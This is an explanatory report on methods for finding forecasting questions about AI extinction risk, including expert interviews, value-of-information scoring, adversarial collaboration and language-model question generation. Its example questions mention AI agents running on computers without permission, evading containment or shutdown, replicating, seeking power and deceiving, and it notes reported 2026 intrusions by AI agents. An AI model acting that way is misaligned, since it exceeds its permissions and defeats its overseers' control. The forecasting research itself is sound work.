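A conditional tree is a diagram that links a series of nearer events to the ultimate question. It shows how likely each event is and how much it would change the probability of what comes later. For example, an engineer advising the government on audits might start with a 10% chance of $10 billion of damage by the end of 2035 and add three events:

- By the end of September 2027, the outside tester gets past the containment of three large developers. The engineer's estimate rises to 30%.
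- By 2030, an agent also keeps itself running for a month on computers it has no permission to use. The estimate rises to 45%.
- By 2033, such an agent also shuts down a national payment network for a day. The estimate rises to 80%.

The events don't have to cause the outcome, so insurers' refusal to cover damage by agents would also qualify.

A complete tree also includes the paths on which some events don't happen. Three yes-or-no events make eight paths, too many for an hour's conversation, so the interviewers usually followed only the path on which the risk rises at every step. If an expert's estimate was already very high, the interviewers sometimes asked for events that would lower it.

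The tree is a simple Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of events depend on each other. Interviewees learned the basics in about ten minutes.

### The hour-long interview

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | The interviewer explained conditional trees, the prize and the confidentiality rules |
| 5–10 minutes | The interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, named the main forces behind it and discussed suitable dates |
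| 15–20 minutes | The interviewee chose a first event and gave a new estimate |
| 10–15 minutes | The same for a second, later date |
| 10–15 minutes | The same for a third date |
| 5 minutes | Closing questions, such as whom the interviewee disagreed with but respected |

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Many interviewees hesitated to give a probability. The institute's guide advises interviewers to ask for a rough figure, insist on a single number, and refuse estimates that assume a particular policy, such as "very likely if we do nothing".

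Interviewees then listed events that could happen by the first date and would raise their estimate a lot. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely, although for later dates they could assume that the earlier events had happened. After five to ten minutes, the interviewer read the list back, and the interviewee picked the best event or combined several. The interviewee then re-estimated the extinction risk, supposing that the chosen event had happened. On average, the chosen events nearly doubled the estimate.

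The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the "highest value" questions. It didn't explain how it would measure value, so interviewees who wanted the prize had to guess whose minds a question should change. It adopted percent of maximum VOI as its measure only after it had collected the ratings.

The experts suggested indicators as varied as a US president with extreme conspiracy beliefs, AI systems that direct the lives of tens of thousands of followers, and robots that do half of all complex physical jobs. A team of writers turned the suggestions into forecasting questions. McCaslin and colleagues count 75 questions, but 15 of them have no finished wording.

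### Who took part

The institute wanted experts with all four combinations of views, expecting either fast or slow progress in AI and rating the risk either high or low. It looked for them through its funders and its own contacts, and most of those it found were worried. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in the institute's earlier tournament on existential risk had said 3%. To partly balance the group, it also interviewed three superforecasters who put the chance below 10%.

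This matters less for collecting ideas than it would for estimating the risk, since a worried person can suggest a good question. But worried people probably think more about how things could go wrong than about what would show that the danger is passing, and the interviewers mostly asked for bad news. An official who wants to know when to relax the rules would need a different list.

### The comparison with forecasting platforms

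Eight superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, first rated the questions, spending about a minute on each. The institute also asked five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well to rank the questions. It used both sets of judgments to choose 11 of the 13 interview questions that went into a longer survey, in which superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. It picked the other two at random from the bottom half of the list, as a check on the screening.

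The superforecasters also rated ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. The institute had picked these questions mainly because many people were taking part in them. Two examples were whether a language model would beat a top chess player and whether AI could make a full-length film on request.

Eleven experts with a high average estimate of the risk (17%) rated some of the questions too, with four to six experts per question. The table gives each question's average percent of maximum VOI:

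| Question | Deadline | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is inadequate | 2050 | Interview | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel or other basics | 2030 | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | Interview | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
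| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen is feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | Interview | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | Interview | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | 2027 | Platform | 0.28% | Not asked |
| AI passes a strict version of the Turing test | 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
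| AI outscores graduate students in a broad exam | 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |

(Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

Among the superforecasters, nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. For questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). For later questions they were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). The scores of the ten platform questions add up to about 1.2%, less than the score of the pathogen question alone.

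With so few raters, one person can change a question's rank. The question about people losing access to money or voting averaged 3.55%, but it would average about 0.5% without the forecaster who scored it at 25%. The interview questions for 2030 would still average about 0.8% without that rating, compared with roughly 0.1% for the platform questions, so their overall lead doesn't depend on it.

The order within the interview set is much less certain. No difference between any two questions in the main survey was statistically significant. When McCaslin and colleagues simulated other samples by redrawing from their respondents, the power-seeking question beat the other long-range questions in 87% of comparisons. The question about a million deaths had the highest average but won only 67%. Someone choosing one long-range indicator from this list might reasonably prefer the power-seeking question.

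### Why even the best scores are so low

The best of the 75 questions scored 6.34%, which means that the superforecasters expected, on average, that its answer would remove about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction. The answer to a question with such a low score can still change a forecaster's mind a lot.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 0.25% and gives some event a 10% chance. If the event would triple the risk to 0.75%, the question scores only 2.2% of the maximum. There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen, in which case the forecaster's estimate falls only to 0.19%. The question about a million deaths is an extreme case. The superforecasters gave a "yes" a 6% chance on average and said it would multiply the risk by 23.

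The best platform question scored 0.28%, which is weak by comparison. If a forecaster's current estimate is 0.25%, a question whose answer is equally likely to raise it to 0.3% or lower it to 0.2% would get about the same score, and few people would change their plans over a shift that small.

A single question about 2030 is unlikely to settle what happens by 2100, since most of the relevant events will come later. The scores suggest that watching a few indicators won't end the debate about extinction by 2030. At best, officials would learn that the danger is several times larger than they had thought, or slightly smaller.

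### Whether the comparison was fair

The institute chose most of the interview questions because they seemed informative and the platform questions because they were popular. McCaslin and colleagues point out that platforms don't try to find informative questions, and that people often take part because the subject interests them. So the result is good evidence against using a platform's most popular questions as indicators, but much weaker evidence that interviews find better questions than platforms contain.

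The screening may have contributed as much as the interviews. The two random picks from the bottom half of the interview list scored 0.02% and 0.26%, an average of 0.14%, while the ten platform questions averaged 0.12%. Two questions are far too few to settle the matter. A fairer test would put all 265 questions in the institute's platform collection through the same one-minute screen and compare the best of both lists.

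The screen was poor. One-minute and 20-minute ratings hardly agreed for questions resolving by 2030. Everyone who rated the deep learning revenue question in the first round gave it zero, yet it came second among those questions in the longer survey. It was kept only because the five colleagues had ranked it highly. Their rankings weren't reliable either, since one of the random picks, about AI systems buying goods on their own, came second among the experts' ratings of questions for 2030. The institute may well have discarded some good questions.

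The nine-fold advantage also comes entirely from superforecasters who thought extinction very unlikely. The experts rated only two of the platform questions, and one of them, the exam question, ranked third of the 13 questions they saw, ahead of most of the interview questions. So there is little evidence that worried experts would find popular platform questions so uninformative.

### What the platforms neglected

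McCaslin and colleagues also compared the subjects of the 75 interview questions with those of the 265 platform questions. They sorted both sets into four categories and allowed a question to belong to several. The percentages are shares of all the category labels they assigned:

| Category | Interview questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment | 36% | 48% |
| Social, political and economic matters | 24% | 33% |
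| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Concrete harms from AI | 20% | 7% |

The gap was largest for concrete harms, such as deaths, financial losses and threats to political order. About a third of the interview questions involved such harms, compared with a tenth of the platform questions. But the platforms had more questions in absolute terms, both about harms (27, compared with 25 from the interviews) and about alignment (47, compared with 25). The platforms might therefore already have covered everything the experts raised.

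McCaslin compared the experts' ideas about alignment with the most similar questions on forecasting platforms. Of 31 ideas, the platforms fully or mostly covered two, partly covered 12, mostly missed 12 and completely missed five. A platform already had a question about an accident that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $1 billion. The largest gaps were in questions about what AI developers think about safety and about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. No platform had a question close to whether young machine learning researchers would come to take alignment seriously.

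These ratings are only suggestive because McCaslin made them alone and had conducted 11 of the interviews, so she knew which ideas came from the experts. A blind rating by several outsiders would take little effort and be more convincing. She also looked for a single platform question to match each idea, although two or three together might cover it.

Questions about a neglected subject may not be informative. The superforecasters gave low scores to several questions about alignment, so whether the platforms should add more alignment questions depends on whose uncertainty they want to reduce.

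### Where experts and superforecasters differed

Both groups found some questions about concrete harms informative, but only the experts gave high scores to questions about whether alignment had succeeded. Their top question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. To count as an aligned AGI, a system must do well on tests of knowledge, programming and alignment, and safety researchers must be fairly confident that it isn't pretending to be aligned.

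On average, a "yes" to that question would lead the experts to multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 1.5 and the superforecasters to multiply theirs by 0.8. The experts presumably expect AGI by then and would take the answer to mean that it was dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody had built AGI. Asking separately whether AGI exists and whether it is aligned would show which of these beliefs the groups disagree about.

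The experts also found questions about 2040 to 2070 more informative than those about 2030, with averages of 5.9% and 0.6% (p = .043). For the superforecasters, the two averages were almost the same. The experts' result is awkward for a method meant to find early warnings, because the people in the study who worried most about AI expected to learn little from the near-term events they rated.

McCaslin and colleagues tentatively suggest that if government officials mainly track AI capabilities and investment, they may overvalue those signals. The ratings they collected give this only mixed support, because the superforecasters ranked revenue from deep learning third of all 23 questions, and the experts ranked the exam question, which is about capabilities, third of 13.

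The experts thought extinction would be about twice as likely if AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or travel by 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that such a shock might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The institute cautioned that only a handful of experts had answered, and said they may not expect this kind of harm to provoke a useful response. In another of the institute's projects, a largely overlapping group said that a series of deadlier incidents would lower their estimate, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

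A question about a disaster can therefore score low because the disaster would show that AI is dangerous but also make people more careful, and these two effects cancel out. The question about a million deaths avoids this by also requiring an inadequate response. A "yes" is then clearly bad news, but a "no" could mean either that the disaster never happened or that governments dealt with it well.

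### What went wrong in the interviews

McCaslin and colleagues report several problems with the interviews. The interviewers often ran out of time. They initially used fixed dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these didn't suit people who expected AGI soon, so the institute let later interviewees choose their own. Some interviewees, "by and large" older professors, wouldn't keep to the format, and the writers sometimes couldn't turn their answers into forecasting questions. The interviewers also stopped asking people to rank each other's events because it took too long.

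They also forgot to ask how likely an event was, although they asked how much it would change the interviewee's estimate. Without that probability, nobody can calculate how informative interviewees found their own suggestions. The updated script includes the question.

Interviewees also tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and the 10% minimum may have encouraged this by giving them a low number to aim for. Choosing an improbable event can greatly lower a question's score. In the audit example, suppose a "yes" would double the advisers' estimate from 10% to 20%. The question then scores 1.6% of the maximum if the event has a 10% chance, and 11% if it has a 40% chance. An interviewer could ask for events that are 20% to 60% likely and see whether the scores improve.

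Other choices remain untested. An interviewer could start with the latest date and work back, as Wright and Goodwin suggest for scenarios. The institute expects this would probably produce quite different answers, but doesn't know whether they would be better. It also thinks it could be interesting to vary whether interviewers ask for good or bad news.

Some open discussion at the start got people thinking, and a diagram on the screen helped them keep track. Many experts said the format led them to ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. The institute also advises interviewers not to fill silences and to finish their notes within an hour, while they still remember what the expert meant.

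The method's main practical drawback is the labour it takes. The interviews took about 24 hours of participants' time. If the superforecasters followed the instruction to spend 20 minutes per question, they spent nearly 60 more hours on the longer ratings. Eight people helped write the questions. The experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards, which is partly why the expert scores are based on so few answers.

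McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter trees, with only one or two finished questions per interview, and suggest that language models or a paid crowd could do some of the writing and screening. A government with one decision to make could probably get much of the benefit from five or six interviews if it chose experts who disagree.

### What has happened since

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues invited the public to forecast the ultimate question and four of the best indicators on Metaculus. They also asked for forecasts of extinction conditional on each indicator. Few people took part. The question about shutting down a power-seeking AI system had 12 forecasters in October 2024. *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which is about people losing access to money or voting, had 16 by January 2025. Popular questions in the institute's comparison had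 attracted hundreds.

Manifold had even less activity. Its question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had five traders in December 2025, who put the probability at 34%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Too few people took part for either figure to mean much. Manifold's conditional question about extinction, which covers all four indicators, had two traders in May 2026.

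McCaslin and colleagues suspected that their questions would be less fun to forecast because they are long and technical. An organisation that wants good forecasts on such questions will probably have to pay for them.

The main research follow-up is Dai and colleagues' test of language models. Using market prices avoids relying on what people say would change their minds, but it requires an ultimate question that many people are betting on and that resolves fairly soon, so it can't show which events ought to change anyone's estimate of extinction by 2100.

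### What 2030 can test

Apart from the planned check on whether forecasters update as they predicted, the answers in 2030 will show which group better predicted the nearer events. On average, the two groups gave these probabilities:

| By 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel or other basics | 16% | 37% |
| A leading developer's AI behaves deceptively | 32% | 66% |
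| AI systems do a large amount of buying on their own | 35% | 54% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 33% | 17% |
| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen is feasible and fairly cheap | 39% | 25% |

Five questions are too few to show which group forecasts better, and some of the answers may be less informative than their ratings suggest. For example, the second question would resolve "yes" if a leading lab publicly reported, even once, that its own model had been deceptive. Resolving the last question will require a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists, which someone will have to organise and pay for.

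The long-range question about power-seeking may resolve early, because it counts hacking as power-seeking and AI agents had already intruded on other organisations' systems by 2026. If a developer tried to disable one of those agents because of the intrusion, and the agent had cost at least $5 million to develop, the question would resolve "yes" more than 20 years before its deadline. Forecasters who had something more serious in mind might then barely change their estimates.

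None of this will show whether the highest-rated questions helped predict extinction, because the extinction question doesn't resolve until 2100. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest trying the method on subjects where the important questions resolve sooner, and the institute has already run a version with baseball games. A study of AI could use an ultimate question that resolves within two years, such as whether total insured losses from AI agents will exceed a certain amount. It could give one group of forecasters the answers to the highest-rated cruxes as they come in and another group the answers to popular questions on forecasting platforms, then compare the groups' Brier scores.

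## Finding the questions behind a disagreement

The interviewers asked each expert what would change their own mind. Two people who disagree instead need a question whose answer would bring their views closer together, and such a question can look almost worthless to both of them.

The advisers Ana and Ben put the chance of $10 billion of damage from uncontrolled agents at about 20% and 2%. Suppose they agree that the chance would be 20% if, by September 2027, an agent has kept itself running for a month on computers it has no permission to use, and 2% if none has. But Ana is 99% sure that this will happen, and Ben is 99% sure that it won't. Each expects to learn very little from the answer, so the question scores only 0.3% of maximum VOI for Ana and 2.8% for Ben. Yet either answer would end their disagreement, so the question's value of discrimination (VOD), the expected reduction in that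 disagreement, is 100%.

A question can also have a negative VOD, for example if one person would learn a lot from the answer and the other would ignore it.

### Double crux and adversarial collaboration

Double crux is a conversation technique for finding what a disagreement depends on. Suppose Ana wants the government to require audits and Ben doesn't. Each looks for a belief that supports their own position and that the other rejects. Ana might believe that developers miss serious holes in their own containment, while Ben believes they find nearly all of them. If each would change their mind about audits on learning that the other was right about containment, they have a double crux. They check that they really would change their minds, then repeat the process on this narrower disagreement. Eventually they may reach something they can look up or forecast, such as how many serious flaws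 a trial audit will find that the developers had missed.

Sabien calls the account of the technique in *Double Crux* preliminary and tentative, and the evidence for the technique is mostly its users' own experience. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann partly inspired it. The theorem shows that ideally rational people can't disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities and their current probabilities and rationality are common knowledge among them. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is a problem. If Ana and Ben started from different views of how the world works, they could both reason perfectly and still disagree.

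Adversarial collaboration is a more formal method for scientists. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered it out of frustration with unproductive debates. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve it, then jointly gather that evidence and publish the results, whoever turns out to be right. Few scholars give up their theory afterwards. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated".

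People who disagree about AI in 2100 can't run the decisive experiment. They can only agree on which nearer events to watch.

### The concerned and the skeptical

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this after its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion during the tournament barely moved experts and superforecasters toward each other. Critics suspected that the participants hadn't engaged enough or hadn't understood the arguments.

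In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe a smaller and more intensive attempt in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

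The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to recent progress in AI, not to anything the skeptics had said.

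Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. The table shows some of the questions that resolve by 2030. It lists the median percent of maximum VOI in each group and the median VOD, as a share of current disagreement, across all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

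| Question | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptics | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% | 2.11% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in theory | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
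| The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues see no other overlap between the groups' best questions, but that depends on their choice to rank questions by absolute VOI. If questions are ranked by percent of maximum VOI instead, the one about AI replicating itself comes second among the skeptics. That rank is uncertain, because a ten-minute version of the same question scored only 0.05% with them.

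### The best question and the worst

The replication question did most to reduce disagreement. It asks whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models have all three abilities. For the pair with the median VOD, a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, the forecasts were:

| | Chance of "yes" on the crux | Risk of catastrophe now | After "yes" | After "no" |
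|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is now 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would widen it to 30.3 and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. Combining their odds gives a 22% chance of a "yes", so the expected gap is about 21.7 points. The best near-term question would therefore close about one point of the gap. (Rosenberg and colleagues give an expected gap of 21.5 points, apparently because they apply the 5.35% from the VOD calculation, which isn't in percentage points, to the gap itself.)

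Even that one point depends on Blake being at least partly right about how likely the crux is to resolve "yes". If the true chance is Yael's 31.5%, the gap will stay the same on average. They expect to converge mainly because evaluators may find nothing, which would reassure Yael. Blake's forecast would hardly change whatever the evaluators find.

Some pairs could expect an answer to remove much more of their disagreement. A skeptic called Flint gave the replication question a 1% chance of a "yes", and a concerned participant called Riley gave it 55%. They could expect its answer to remove 23% of their disagreement and narrow the gap from about 29 points to 24.

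The question about alignment researchers was the worst for bringing people's forecasts together, although the concerned group found it the most informative of those resolving by 2030. Riley's forecast would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried, and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of becoming less worried and Claire gave them 1%, so Riley would most likely become more worried while Claire's forecast stayed the same. The gap between their forecasts would grow from 30 points to an expected 33.

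The replication question is also vaguely worded. One skeptic objected that a model might have the three abilities only barely, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was confused about how the Institute had operationalized several things. The vagueness could matter in cases like the 2026 intrusions by AI agents. An agent that briefly uses another company's computers has arguably acquired resources, but it hasn't necessarily replicated itself or evaded a serious attempt to shut it down.

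### Why so much of the gap would remain

Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments much as that side would have. Some participants still felt misunderstood, so there may have been a deeper misunderstanding.

Part of the explanation is that a coherent forecaster who currently gives a probability of 0.1% can't see more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. Another part is that, as with the interview questions, most of the relevant events will come after 2030.

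The groups also disagreed about the long run, though less than their headline forecasts suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. Many questions about AI's abilities may have scored badly because both sides expect powerful AI and disagree about what follows.

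Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median forecasts were:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(Medians don't have to add up.) The similar totals are weak evidence of agreement, because the list combines extinction with misery that people could recover from, and nobody has a track record of forecasting centuries ahead.

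The two groups also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would soon wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than they are.

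These starting points lead to very different numbers. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, the risk is about 3%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, with the same odds, the risk is about 97%. Waiting to see whether one of these events happens won't show which list is the right starting point.

### When no near-term question will settle it

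The study doesn't rule out better questions. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would update if several cruxes resolved the same way, so a set of questions might close more of the gap than the best single one.

The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked about AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate. Concerned participants also often expected new policies to change their minds very little, but several lowered their estimates during the project because of growing attention from policymakers.

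Still, 22 people spent roughly a thousand hours looking for such questions, and the typical pair expected their best shared question to close about a twentieth of the gap between them. Some disagreements probably have no near-term forecasting question that would settle them, and an official who waits for one could miss the deadline for the decision.

Looking for options that both sides would accept can help. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that audits would cut the risk of $10 billion of damage by a fifth. Given their different estimates of that risk, the cut is four percentage points for Ana, worth $400 million, and 0.4 points for Ben, worth $40 million. They disagree about audits that cost $200 million, but both should accept a smaller programme that achieves the same reduction for $30 million. One skeptic in the study went further, arguing that policy should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing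 60% of humanity just as it would to a 25% chance.

### Three disagreements about how AI will develop

Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They trace the disagreement to three issues, all of which came up in the institute's study:

- **Capability:** Are current methods enough? Some skeptics thought dangerous AI would require new conceptual breakthroughs, while some concerned participants thought that extending or combining existing methods could be enough.
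- **Diffusion:** How fast will AI spread through the economy? Skeptics stressed how long people take to adopt new technology.
- **Takeoff:** How fast will gains in capability compound? Concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up the research that produces better AI.

Each of these subjects needs an observable event to become a question. For takeoff, the institute's participants forecast whether, by 2030, the computing needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within one month. The median concerned participant gave this a 15% chance and the median skeptic 2%. It was one of the better questions for reducing disagreement, but such an extreme drop probably won't happen even if gains do compound.

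A milder version might be "During 2028, will the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed score on a private test fall at least tenfold, according to a named outside evaluator?" One concerned participant in 2023 put the trend at tenfold every two years, so a "yes" would mean progress at least twice that fast. Someone who expects AI to accelerate research should give it a higher probability than someone who expects slow experiments or scarce chips to hold research back.

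One lucky discovery could also produce a "yes". A second question, whether the fall will be larger in 2029 than in 2028, would test more directly whether the gains are compounding.

### Comparing how beliefs fit together

The institute gave everyone the same questions and compared the scores. Hickman, who worked on that study, and Agrawal think this misses much of what people disagree about. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), they propose that each person draw their own tree of cruxes and then forecast the questions in the other person's tree.

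In one example, Arjun thinks in terms of "institutional competence", so once he knows how a government handled one crisis, he can guess how it will handle the next. A second question tells him almost nothing new. Bernice thinks a government can be good at handling one kind of crisis and bad at another, so she needs both answers. If researchers score each question separately, Arjun and Bernice could get identical results, and nobody would notice that they think differently.

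Comparing trees could show whether two people disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or how it relates to other events. If the event has a deadline, they can settle the first kind of disagreement by waiting, but the other two require an argument about causes. The comparison would take a lot of work, since even ten cruxes make 45 pairs that might be related. Hickman and Agrawal report no test of whether comparing trees brings people closer to agreement, and the institute's participants understood each other's arguments fairly well without their views converging.

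A more basic difficulty is that two people may mean different things by the same words, which Hickman and Agrawal themselves describe as thinking with different "primitives". If asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a harmless case that only technically counts. They can then fill in the same tree while forecasting different events.

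They may even differ about what a probability should express. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with one side that certainly has a star and three others that might. Someone could reasonably answer one in six if asked how confident to be that a star will come up, counting only the side they know about, and four in six if asked whether a star could come up. CSET argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and recommends reporting both kinds of number, as "belief" and "plausibility".

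Some of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned could have arisen if the skeptics counted mainly the dangers that somebody has demonstrated and the concerned also counted those that nobody can rule out. Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for an ordinary probability, so the effect may be small. Organisers could check by asking each person for two probabilities, a lower one that counts only demonstrated dangers and an upper one that also counts those nobody can rule out. If a skeptic's upper figure were close to a concerned participant's original forecast, the two would disagree less than their original forecasts suggest.

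## Using language models to propose questions

Interviews and debates take a lot of people's time and yield a few dozen questions. Language models can write that many in minutes. They have also become good at answering forecasting questions, so many organisations are now limited mainly by a shortage of questions worth answering.

### How well AI systems forecast

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = .935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did 12 points worse than the professionals, so the choice of bots matters a lot.

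The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) abandoned his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, though he works with an AI forecasting company. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It says language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, but calls the sample small. It also cites Metaculus's reports that professionals led "by a large margin", a finding that no longer fits the 2026 results.

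Most of this evidence concerns events a few months away. It doesn't show that bots can forecast the damage AI agents will have done by 2035, and nobody has shown that people can either.

### Generating questions and filtering them

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes many questions and discards most of them. An AI agent with web search reads a text, such as a news article or a company's revenue forecast, and proposes one to seven rough questions. Another agent adds precise resolution criteria to each. Three more agents then check whether good research and judgment would improve a forecast, whether the question is unambiguous, and whether an agent could find the answer later. The system keeps only the questions that get the top rating on all three checks, then removes duplicates.

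Web search was essential. In earlier trials without it, models invented sources and proposed outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when it had already been postponed to 2026.

From 2,500 texts, the system produced 14,073 candidates and kept 1,499. Outside forecasters rated 149 of these. They accepted 112, called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. (The paper gives 122 accepted, but only 112 fits its percentages.) An expert who carefully resolved another 100 found three with no valid answer, one because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 4% of the questions are unusable, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. With only 100 questions checked, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus but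 is unlikely to be much worse.

The system doesn't check whether a question's answer would change anyone's mind about something larger, so a clear question can still be useless as a crux. About 71% of the questions resolved "no", and one common type asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, which almost never happened. When Bosse and colleagues sorted the questions by subject, none of the 12 groups was about AI, because the source texts were mostly general news. An organisation that wants questions about AI would have to supply different texts.

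Some other systems generate questions to train forecasting models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes one that writes up to three questions from each news article. Dai and colleagues point out that such systems generally work backwards from an event that has already happened. This suits training because the answer is known, but it favours events that made the news, and a crux can matter just as much when nothing happens.

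Some evidence suggests that proposing smaller questions helps a model answer a larger one. For 500 of their questions, Bosse and colleagues had an agent write three to five subquestions, then research and forecast them. A model that saw this material improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, where always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. But the model also had more research to draw on, some of it two days newer. Giving a control group the same amount of extra research without the subquestions would show how much the subquestions contributed.

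### Scoring questions by market prices

Dai and colleagues built CruxBench to test whether models can propose informative questions. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, leaving out sports, cryptocurrency, weather and markets with little trading. For each question they picked a period of up to 30 days in which the outcome was still uncertain. They gave eight language models, which couldn't search the web, up to ten news articles from before that period and told each to propose one crux that would resolve within it.

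Another AI agent later worked out each crux's answer and when it became public. Dai and colleagues then compared the ultimate question's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average in the 24 hours after. They scored the change by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, which on average equals the value of information (VOI). A crux the agent couldn't resolve scored zero.

They also calculated two reference scores. One is the average over all hours in the period, which is the score a crux would get if it resolved at a random time. The other is the score for the hour with the largest price change, an hour that someone could pick only in hindsight.

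| | Average score (bits) | Average price change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect hindsight | 0.129 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 2.7 |
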